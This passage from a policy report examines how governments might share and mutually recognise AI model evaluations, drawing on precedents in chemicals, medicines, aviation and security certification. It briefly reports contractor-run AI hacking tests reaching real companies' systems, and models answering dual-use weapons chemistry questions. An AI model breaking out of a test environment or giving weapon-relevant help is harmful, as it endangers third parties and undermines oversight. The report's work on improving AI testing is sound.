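To avoid this, governments have started building tests that developers never see. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, or AITE. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, anyone who accepts the rules can take part. An organisation with specialist data, such as a genomics laboratory, can supply questions and learn how leading models perform on them. A developer can submit a model and see how it compares with others, but does not get the questions.

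NIST provides the computer systems and the scoring, and the participants contribute the data and the models. The programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text, on subjects including quantum science and public safety. The same arrangement could work for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous, although the programme is not designed for that.

The American institute, CAISSI, has gone further in that direction by developing DualChem with the company Scale AI. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone making a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about thirty frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially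 dangerous. Scale's Max Fenkell said the questions had to be new to every model.

Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. This doesn't mean the test is biased, but a firm in that position has to keep the people who write secret questions well away from those who prepare training data. Governments that rely on outside firms for secret tests would need to check that those firms keep the two groups apart.

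Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The institutes found the wrong file name in the hacking puzzle because they could read the puzzle and the transcripts. If only one organisation can see a test, a mistake like that may go unnoticed for years. One compromise would be to let a few experts from other countries inspect a sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish questions once testers have stopped using them.

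### Access to models, and state secrets

Testing an AI model with secret questions requires protecting both the questions and the model's weights. If testers send their questions to a developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy. If the developer sends the weights to the testers, someone could steal them. The safest solution is probably a secure facility where the model runs without the developer seeing the questions or the testers being able to copy the weights. Someone would have to build and guard this facility, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to trust ten governments with its most valuable property.

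Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, so a developer can choose the tester that asks the fewest questions. NPR describes the relationship between companies and outside evaluators as lopsided, because there are no common rules. The joint exercises largely avoided this difficulty by using models that anyone could download.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for keeping evaluators independent. Developers should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that test them, and payment should never depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they publish and disclose what access they had. The letter also recommends that developers use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. These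 conditions would also be useful for a government institute, which may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass a national champion.

A good test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon might contain classified information, which the United States could not simply give to Kenya, or even to the company that made the model. Officials can instead share something they have derived from the classified material. In 2025, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

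Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure" of test results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that evaluators would publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous questions and successful ways of getting round safeguards. The other members could then see how an institute had tested a model for nuclear knowledge, but could not repeat the test. They would have to trust the institute's marking, which is much easier if the institute has done well in open comparisons.

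### Computing power and staff

Computing power need not be a great obstacle to exercises on the scale of those so far. In the hacking exercise, two agents each attempted 119 puzzles ten times. If every attempt had used its full 2.5 million tokens, the total would have been about 6 billion tokens, or roughly $60,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Many attempts used far less. Testing a frontier model at its limits costs more. An attempt that uses 100 million tokens would cost $1,000 at the same price, and testers may need hundreds of them.

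Each country appears to have paid for its own part of the exercises. This is simple, but it means that the richest institutes do most of the technical work and so choose most of the methods. A common fund for computing power would help small institutes run tests themselves instead of only marking the results.

Skilled people are harder to share. The agent exercise had about seventy listed contributors, including cybersecurity specialists and speakers of nine languages. Australia has drawn on researchers at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). But the February 2025 exercise had only a few reviewers for most languages, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The French institute advises testers who are short of people to first identify the decision a test will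 inform, and to start with a quick version. It would also make sense for institutes to specialise. For example, Kenya could mark Swahili answers for everyone, and Britain could lend cybersecurity experts in return.

### One contractor for several developers

Developers already share some testing through private contractors such as Irregular, which specialises in testing the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. In 2026, tests that Irregular ran reached the systems of real companies, although the models were supposed to be attacking imitation targets.

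Sharing a contractor can make such accidents rarer, but each one can affect more developers. Suppose five developers each run their own tests, and each has a 2% chance a year of letting a model out by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a one in ten chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that at least one developer has an accident that year, but almost no chance that all five do. If all five use one contractor with the same 2% chance of a mistake, the chance of an accident falls to 2%, but a single mistake can affect all five. It can also cast doubt on all their test results at once, when governments most want to know what the models can do. An international testing centre would have the same weakness.

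Developers still have good reason to share a specialist contractor, which may well make fewer mistakes than five developers each working alone. But somebody other than the contractor should check that the test environment is isolated before a test begins, and at least one other organisation should be able to run the most important tests.

Cybersecurity tests are especially hard to isolate because the tasks may need the internet. In the joint hacking exercise, agents had trouble getting online in almost all of the roughly forty harder Intercode puzzles, sometimes when they needed to download a file. Opening the connection would have fixed this but created a more dangerous problem. The Network advises testers to turn off internet access unless it is essential. If a puzzle needs a file from a website, testers can copy it to the test machine beforehand and leave the connection closed.

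## Accepting another country's tests and approvals

A German company that has fed a new pesticide to rats for two years can submit the study in Japan, and the Japanese regulator cannot demand another merely because the first was done abroad. The regulator can still interpret the results differently and keep the pesticide off the market. No such rule exists for AI, so although members of the International Network learned a good deal from their joint exercises about why their scores differ, none has to accept another's score.

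Governments can accept test data, inspections, certificates or whole approval decisions from abroad. Accepting more saves more work but also means relying more on others' judgement.

| What a country accepts | Example | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Safety studies of chemicals | The right to demand a repeat because a study is foreign | Its own reading of the data and its own decision |
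| Inspections | Medicine factories in the EU and the US | Routine visits of its own | The decision on the medicine, and the right to inspect in exceptional cases |
| Certificates | Airworthiness and type certificates | Some or all of its own review of the design | The power to ground an aircraft |
| Approval decisions | The UK's International Recognition Procedure | Most of its own scientific review | The final decision |

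### Test data

The pesticide rule comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. Under its Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, members must accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the work follows the OECD's test guidelines and good laboratory practice, according to OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data*. The test guidelines describe how to run each kind of study. Good laboratory practice is a set of quality rules for planning, recording and archiving the work. Government inspectors check that laboratories follow these quality rules. Seven non-members have also joined the system, according to OECD figures.

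A regulator gives up very little under this system. It can still disagree with the laboratory's conclusions, set a stricter limit on residues in food, or ask for a kind of study the guidelines do not cover.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its whole chemicals programme saves a net €309 million a year, nearly all of it from tests that companies do not have to repeat. Pesticides account for about two-thirds. Testing a new one costs around €21.5 million, and companies launch about eleven a year, each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that, without common methods, regulators in each additional region would reject 35% of the data:

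Saving = 11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% comes from surveys of the industry, and nobody can observe what regulators would have done without the system. If they would have rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million. That is still several times the roughly €8 million the programme costs governments and the OECD each year.

### One agreement, six industries

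Another country's inspections are harder to accept than its measurements, because an inspection depends more on what the inspector chose to examine. The United States and the European Union tried to accept each other's inspections in several industries at once, and most of the attempt failed.

Countries can recognise each other's rules or only each other's checks. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the European Court of Justice made Germany admit a French liqueur that was weaker than German law allowed, so Germany had to accept the French rule. Under the transatlantic agreement of 1998, an American laboratory could certify that a telephone met European rules, and a European laboratory could certify that one met American rules, but neither side accepted the other's rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, point out that recognising only checks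 can save less than it seems to. Assessors have to learn two sets of rules, and a manufacturer may still need two sets of tests, or even two production lines.

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) had six annexes, covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices. The two parties signed all six together under one legal framework, so comparing how each one fared is a rough natural experiment.

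The telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes came into operation in December 2000 and stayed in use, according to the case study in the OECD's *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*. The annex on boats started the same year, but American boat builders mostly kept using the European certifiers they already knew. Because the boat annex covered only safety, it lapsed in 2006 after the EU added rules on noise and emissions.

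The electrical safety annex never worked. Under its terms, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration was to rely on European authorities for visits to European laboratories. The agency insisted on making its own visits, charged for them, and rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. The medical devices annex was defunct by 2003. The medicines annex formally remained in force, but neither side used it. The annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade.

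The medicines annex failed even though the FDA had negotiated strong protections for itself. Holston (1998), an FDA deputy commissioner, described them to Congress in *Testimony on the Agreement on Mutual Recognition*. During a three-year transition, the FDA would train and inspect alongside each European authority, then decide whether that authority's system was "equivalent", meaning similar enough that its inspection reports would show whether a factory met American rules. Decisions needed unanimity, so the FDA could not be outvoted. After the transition, each side would "normally endorse" the other's reports, but could ask questions or send its own inspectors if it had serious concerns. The FDA also needed help with inspections, because it had inspected 390 foreign firms in 1997 and told Congress that it lacked the capacity to inspect as many as it should.

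But the EU then had fifteen member states, each with its own inspectors, laws and procedures, and the FDA complained that it received too little money to assess them. Trade officials wanted the agreement more than the regulators did. The OECD's case study cites an FDA official who said the agency would not compromise public health for the sake of the balance of trade. The task was possible, since Canada assessed the same fifteen countries within its own, shorter transition period.

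In 2004 the European Commission concluded that agreements of this type were not worth pursuing where the two sides' rules differed substantially. That year it reached one with the United States on marine equipment, such as life jackets, fairly easily, because both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

### The second attempt on medicines

In 2014 the FDA found a cheaper way to assess its European counterparts, which was to observe the audits that EU countries were already doing of each other's inspectorates. In each audit, two countries examined a third. FDA staff had observed 14 of these audits by the time the US and EU renegotiated the medicines annex in 2017, according to Center for Biosimilars' *US and EU Agree on Mutual Recognition of Drug Manufacturing Inspections*. A 2012 law had also given the FDA explicit authority to recognise foreign inspections. *Measuring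 the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes how the agency still had to agree terms with each country for sharing confidential reports and check that that country's inspectors had no conflicts of interest.

The new version of the EU-US mutual recognition agreement let countries join as they qualified, on dates listed in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The EU accepted the FDA's inspections in June 2017, and the FDA accepted a first group that included France, Italy and Spain that November. The FDA accepted Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July, four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have ended, according to RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact*.

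Recognition could also be partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* excludes Malta's inspections of factories that make sterile medicines. For Slovakia, it covers only inspections of certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. A regulator can thus accept another regulator's work in the areas where it has seen competence, without having to judge all of that regulator's work.

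According to Abdoo, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU by December 2019 after reading European inspectors' reports. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for them. These figures show that the agreement saved visits, but they don't measure whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies found surprisingly little data on the results of such agreements anywhere.

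Extending the agreement has been slow. The FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines only in May 2026, and the agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to use inspections the FDA carries out in other countries, case by case.

Mutual recognition succeeded for telephones in 2000 but for medicines only in 2019, partly because telephones were easier to check. Makers of telecommunications equipment increasingly followed international technical standards, and laboratories could check compliance with instruments. Inspecting a factory that makes injections takes more judgement, and a mistake can kill people. Medicines were just as dangerous at the second attempt, but by then the FDA had spent years observing audits, had clearer legal authority, and could accept one country at a time. It also had more to gain, because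 much drug manufacturing had moved to India and China, and inspectors who did not have to visit Ireland could go to those two countries instead. These changes all happened over the same period, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The telecommunications success was also less impressive than it looks, because in 1998 the EU relaxed its rules to let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, which left outside certifiers with less to do. The OECD's case study describes this as ironic, since mutual recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where it is least needed.

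### What the 737 MAX did to trust between regulators

Aviation regulators accept certificates, which record both a finding and the evidence behind it. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, Singapore gives up the chance to review the designs of foreign airliners that land there. A country has more say when it registers an aircraft of foreign design, because it validates the type certificate first.

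Bilateral agreements set how thorough that validation is. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, which took effect in 2011, each side accepts the other's approval of some parts and minor changes as it stands. In a "streamlined" validation, the second agency issues its own approval without a technical review. A new airliner gets a technical review, but the second agency concentrates on selected subjects, such as novel features and differences between the two sets of rules.

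The FAA approved the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it on 27 March, having followed the project alongside the FAA. Many other regulators relied on the FAA's approval. The FAA had itself relied on Boeing's own authorised unit, delegating more of the work to it as the project went on.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that pushed the nose down by moving the tailplane, was new to the 737. In Boeing's original safety analysis, it could move the tailplane by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers involved in certification did not know about the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing presented the system as a small addition to an old design, so foreign validators could easily overlook it. Brazil's regulator listed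 MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, but did not identify the fault that made it dangerous.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and a second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The United States, which had certified the MAX, was one of the last countries to ground it, doing so that afternoon.

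The regulators that acted first were more willing than the FAA to respond to two similar crashes without waiting for an explanation, and they had kept the power to do so. They had no test results that the FAA lacked. A country can therefore accept another's certificate and still protect itself, as long as it has people who can judge when to stop relying on that certificate.

Foreign regulators checked the repair themselves instead of relying only on the FAA. EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve the design changes itself and carry out its own broader review. Canada and EASA each flew the modified aircraft. The FAA cleared it on 18 November 2020 and Brazil a week later, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

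The separate reviews led to some real differences. For example, Canada and the EU let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, and the FAA did not. But all the regulators accepted the same main repair to the software, so the later reviews made airlines wait months for fairly modest gains. Reviewing the original aircraft more independently would have been more useful, provided that somebody chose to examine MCAS, since dozens of regulators reading the same incomplete description could all have missed it.

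### Using another regulator's decision

Since January 2024 Britain has relied on foreign assessments of medicines through its International Recognition Procedure. A company that already has approval in the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore can submit the foreign regulator's assessment with its British application. The British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simpler cases and 110 in others. It can ask questions and refuse approval.

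Legally, Britain gives up less than Singapore does under Article 33, because it never has to approve a medicine. In practice, its assessors rely on a foreign report when they would once have reviewed all the data themselves. If they did this for every medicine, they would eventually lose the skill to do a full review, and so the ability to tell when a foreign report was wrong.

The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic alliance of consumer groups, argues that mutual recognition should never cover product approvals, because domestic regulators would be handing their authority to foreigners or private firms. It also warns that tying two systems together makes each harder to improve. The boats annex had a mild form of this problem, because the agreement stopped working when the EU improved its rules.

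Reliance would be safer if good regulators nearly always reached the same decision. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. Their first decisions agreed 91% of the time. According to Paquet's summary of the study, agreement rose to 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for decisions to be reconsidered. RAPS's *EMA and FDA Historically Agree* adds that the FDA initially rejected eight products that the EMA approved, and the EMA initially rejected one that the FDA approved.

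An agreement rate of 91% offers limited reassurance, because most drug applications are approved. Two agencies that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The disagreements are more informative. One of the two disagreements that remained at the end was over ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, which the EU had approved on condition that further studies confirmed its benefit. The studies did not confirm it, and in 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the approval. A country relying on the EMA would have had the drug for years, unlike one relying on the FDA.

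Two agencies can also approve the same drug for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* found that, for 19 of 28 fast-tracked American cancer approvals that the EMA later followed, the two agencies relied on the same main trials but differed in at least one part of their analysis. The EMA says its expert groups with the FDA do not make joint decisions. The groups may still have helped the two agencies think alike. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

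### Certificates for secure software

The closest precedent for recognising another country's software tests is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which grew out of a 1998 agreement among five countries and now has about thirty members. It covers security products such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory checks a product against a set of security claims, and a national body certifies the result. The other members accept the certificate, but can make exceptions for national security.

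The certificates have seven levels, and members originally recognised the first four. A higher level means the evaluators examined more evidence about the product, not that the product is harder to attack. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, more than two and a half years after it went on sale. The security requirements behind the certificate assumed users were not hostile and would make only accidental or casual attempts to break in. A buyer who saw only the level could easily have misunderstood what the evaluators had checked.

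In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement, so that they have to recognise certificates only up to level 2, unless the evaluators used a "collaborative protection profile", a common set of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a network firewall. At higher levels, evaluations had depended heavily on each laboratory's judgement, and members doubted that laboratories in different countries were doing comparable work. Evaluations had also become slow and expensive. Some European countries kept a separate arrangement for higher levels, especially for smart cards, where a few specialised laboratories knew each other's methods well.

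Members had started by accepting broad certificates and then found that they could trust only narrower ones. Governments could avoid the same problem with AI by recognising answers to specific questions. A certificate that a model is "safe" would hide even more than the Windows certificate did. It would be much easier to interpret a record that a named version failed to complete a particular set of hacking tasks with specified tools and a specified amount of computing power.

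### How many countries should test the same model

Accepting another country's test results could save AI testers a great deal of work. If six countries each test the same ten models a year, they run 60 test campaigns in total. They would run ten if only one country tested each model and the other five accepted its results.

But they would also lose five chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a dangerous ability is present and one test campaign misses it with probability 0.1. Two independent campaigns both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Testers who use similar software and read the same papers are likely to overlook the same things, however. If each has a probability *p* of missing the hazard and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

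P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. The second test cuts the risk by 45%, whereas an independent test would cut it by 90%.

The calculation for more than two countries needs a further assumption. A simple one is that half the time all the testers succeed or fail together, because of something they share, and the other half they err independently. The chance that *n* tests all miss is then 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ.

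| Tests of each model | Campaigns a year | All miss, if independent | All miss, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0505 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

On these figures, two countries should test each model, and the other four could reasonably accept what they find. Going from two tests to six would triple the work and reduce the risk only from 5.5% to 5%. Making the second test less like the first would help much more. If the two testers used different software and wrote their own tasks, and this lowered the correlation to 0.2, the chance that both missed the hazard would be 2.8%.

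The 0.1 is only an example, because the real probabilities are unknown. If testers missed half of all hazards, a third campaign would be worth more. Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If six independent testers each had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, and any one report could delay a release, about 26% of harmless models would be delayed, compared with just under 10% with two testers. Countries would need a way to settle disagreements, such as a third test when the first two conflict.

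The developer should not choose which two countries test its model, because it could pick the most lenient ones. The countries could draw lots to decide, or one tester could always be the developer's home country and the other a foreign one. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, which was already on sale in other countries, is a reason to insist on a foreign tester.

### What AI law allows now

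Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a check by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them. Article 39 lets a body outside the EU do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or offers equivalent assurance. The EU does not appear to have signed such an agreement for AI.

Even if it did, the effect would be limited, because the developers of most high-risk systems can do the required assessment themselves. Notified bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. Article 39 does not cover evaluations of frontier models. It also follows the 1998 pattern, since the foreign body would check systems against European rules. The Commission decided in 2004 that such agreements are seldom worth the effort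 when the partner's own rules are different.

The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate frontier models on its behalf. The Commission could also read a British or Japanese institute's report before deciding whether to test a model itself, but it is not obliged to accept the findings.

Agreements between AI safety institutes have not gone further. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum on research, standards and testing in April 2024. Later that year, each ran its own tests on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and they compared results. Neither promised to accept the other's tests in place of its own in future.

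### Starting with test data

For AI, governments could accept each other's test data sooner than they could adopt the other three kinds of recognition. Several institutes already produce such data, and the Network's advice on record-keeping is a first step towards an equivalent of good laboratory practice. Recognising inspections of AI companies would first require governments to inspect them regularly. No government issues anything like a type certificate for frontier models, so there are no certificates to accept, and there are hardly any approval decisions.

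Under one possible agreement, the testing institute would record its set-up as the Network advises and send the other members the full transcripts along with the scores. The other members would promise not to ask the developer for the same test again without giving a reason, such as a missing language or a fault in the method. Each would remain free to decide that the results are alarming. A Canadian institute could also re-mark the answers under Canadian copyright law without running the model again.

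A developer can change an AI model overnight, whereas a pesticide is the same substance in every country. Test results would therefore apply only to the version that the institute tested, and the developer would have to report later changes. The developer would also have to consent to sharing the results, as drug companies do before WHO passes on its reports. Some tests of what models know about weapons would remain too secret to send abroad.

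Faveri and colleagues advise designing such systems to keep working when trust breaks down. They cite the international telegraph network, which depended on goodwill until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War. Members could check each other's AI test data with little work by repeating a small random sample of the tests. If a tenth of an institute's 1,000 recorded results were wrong, another institute that reran 50 of the tests would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one error, provided it could recognise errors. Models' answers can vary between runs, so the second institute would have to run each of the 50 tests several times.

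Governments could next recognise each other's inspections, probably starting with two or three that have watched each other work, as the FDA did before it accepted its first European partners. They could begin with something narrow, such as how a developer protects its model weights from theft. A small country could already rely on a larger institute's published findings without such an agreement, and would give up only testing that it could not have afforded.

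## Checking the regulators and the evaluators

The FDA watched European inspectors at work before it accepted their reports. No government could do that for every country whose airliners land at its airports, so ICAO audits aviation regulators for all its members. By the start of 2025 it had audited or run related checks in 187 of its 193 member states. Medicines regulators and laboratories have similar arrangements, but AI has almost none. Anyone can set up as an evaluator, and the company whose model is being tested usually decides what the evaluator may see.

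### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO's auditors examine whether a government is able to inspect airlines and aircraft, and whether it does. They do not inspect the airlines or aircraft themselves. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began in 1999, divides a regulator's work into eight "critical elements". Five are things a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three are what the state has to do with them: license people and firms, keep inspecting them afterwards, and get safety problems fixed.

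The auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, ranging from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers 2022 to 2024, when the list had 790 questions. Some do not apply everywhere, since a country that builds no aircraft has no designs to certify. ICAO calls the resulting score "effective implementation":

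Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 70%. All questions count equally, however much they matter to safety, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that affect safety most.

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69% in 2025. In the 159 states with data for the preceding decade, the average had risen by only about six points. Most of the improvement was in the five elements covering what states had set up, where scores rose by an average of 9.6 points between 2014 and 2024, compared with under 4 for licensing, inspecting and fixing problems. Regional scores show the same gap. States in West and Central Africa scored 83% on aviation law, almost as high as Europe's 85%, but 36% on fixing safety problems, compared with 70%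 in Europe.

A country's score can also be old. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme completed 20 activities in 2025, and seven more were postponed. At that pace, reaching every member once would take nearly ten years. The official in charge wants to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not yet decided. The auditors recorded 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985.

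A good score does not guarantee good oversight either. The United States scored about 91% in its 2007 audit, and the FAA later certified the 737 MAX. The audit could show that the FAA had a procedure for supervising Boeing's authorised engineers, but not that those engineers would tell the agency about every software change. The same limit would apply to jurisdictional certification, a proposal to certify countries' oversight of AI in a similar way.

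### A significant safety concern

If auditors find that a state is letting an airline or airport operate below the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk to international flights, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO gives the technical details to every member state, and the state concerned must report regularly on its progress. ICAO cannot ground airlines, so other governments decide whether to restrict flights. It cautions travellers that the concern is about the government's oversight, not any particular airline.

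ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and issued a significant safety concern (SSC) that June. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that the country had satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand replaced its aviation regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017.

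ICAO is much more secretive about its audits of aviation security, which cover areas such as passenger screening. Only member states can see the results, and ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes the information they get as two charts. A public list of badly guarded airports would help hijackers. AI audits would need a similar division between public and restricted results, because a report on how a developer protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

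### Losing the right to add flights

The FAA runs its own checks on foreign regulators and can restrict their airlines' access to the American market. It began these checks in August 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. It has published the results since September 1994, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022).

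The FAA assesses a country's regulator against ICAO's standards, using the same eight elements, and rates it Category 1 if it meets them or Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA may also inspect the foreign airlines' aircraft more often when they land. If the country does not correct the problems in a reasonable time, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke its airlines' permission to fly to the United States.

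Governments respond to these ratings. In January 2014 India's cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more inspectors, days before the FAA lowered the country's rating, and India regained Category 1 in April 2015. Mexico took a little over two years to recover its rating and Israel nearly four. Thailand, which the FAA downgraded in December 2015, needed more than nine years, although ICAO had withdrawn its own concern long before. When Costa Rica lost the Category 1 status it had held since 1996, the Flight Safety Foundation noted that a good rating doesn't last automatically.

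These cases suggest that the threat of lost business gets governments to fix specific faults. They do not show how many of those governments would have acted anyway, because countries were not downgraded at random. The threat also puts little pressure on countries whose airlines have no interest in flying to America or selling seats through American partners.

The evidence that publicity alone works is weaker. In ICAO's repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, scores rose 50 times, by an average of about 21 points, and fell 39 times, by an average of about 15. The net gain was 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme works, but it chooses which countries to audit partly based on earlier results, and countries with unusually bad results would tend to do better next time even if the audits had no effect. ICAO also points to the fall in fatal accidents since 1999, but it acknowledges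 that better technology contributed, and there is no way to tell from its figures how much of the fall was due to the audits.

### Inspectors, drug regulators and laboratories

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme is an international association of more than fifty authorities that inspect medicine factories. An authority that wants to join submits its laws and procedures, and existing members then watch its inspectors at work. The FDA applied in 2005 and did not join until 2011. Members share training, guidance and inspection reports, which gives them grounds to trust one another's inspections, but they have no obligation to accept them. The EU-US agreement on inspections, by contrast, specifies what a regulator must accept.

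WHO assesses medicines regulators as whole organisations, using more than 250 indicators to place each one on a scale from 1 to 4. A regulator at level 3 or above can apply to become a WHO Listed Authority. WHO then looks at how the regulator performs in practice, for example by reading its assessments of medicines. The regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first to be listed, in October 2023.

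The list replaces an older category, "stringent regulatory authorities", which depended mainly on whether a country's regulator had joined or been associated with the ICH by October 2015. That category excluded competent regulators outside the group and did not require those inside it to prove their competence. Members of the International Network of AI institutes could easily acquire a similar status without having to prove theirs.

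Laboratories have a more detailed system, called accreditation. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to employ competent staff, validate its methods, calibrate its instruments and estimate how uncertain its measurements are. The laboratory must also protect its staff from pressure over results and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. An accreditation body sends assessors to watch the tests. It accredits the laboratory only for named kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water cannot claim accreditation for testing pesticides.

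Accreditation bodies also check one another. Under an arrangement dating from 2000, teams from several countries visit each body. The bodies that pass accept reports from laboratories accredited by the others as equally reliable.

Much of this would suit AI testing. An accreditor could watch an evaluator run a set of hacking puzzles, ask for evidence that its automatic marking agrees with human experts, and check whether it finds known faults in a model. The accreditor could not calibrate the test as a laboratory calibrates a scale, because dangerous capability has no standard unit. Accreditation would also be of little use for judging open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards, where the result depends on how inventive the testers are.

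### Who may call itself an AI evaluator

Evaluators don't need a licence to test a frontier model, though they need the developer's permission if it is unreleased. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies can almost dictate the terms.

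The version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. Customers could then at least see who the auditors are. But enrolling is much easier than winning accreditation, because nobody has to watch the auditor work.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have outside audits. NPR's report in the autumn that no law made third-party evaluations compulsory is true only if "evaluation" is taken narrowly to mean testing a model. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan without running any new tests on a model, so a law can require audits and still leave the testing to the company.

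The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker than either. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, so if a company chose a friendly auditor and showed it very little, nobody could use the accord to make the company choose another.

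### Four levels of assurance

A foreign government that receives an audit report needs to know how much the auditors checked and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this.

At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. At level 3, auditors would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither of these last two levels is possible yet, and the paper calls for research and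 trial audits to make them feasible.

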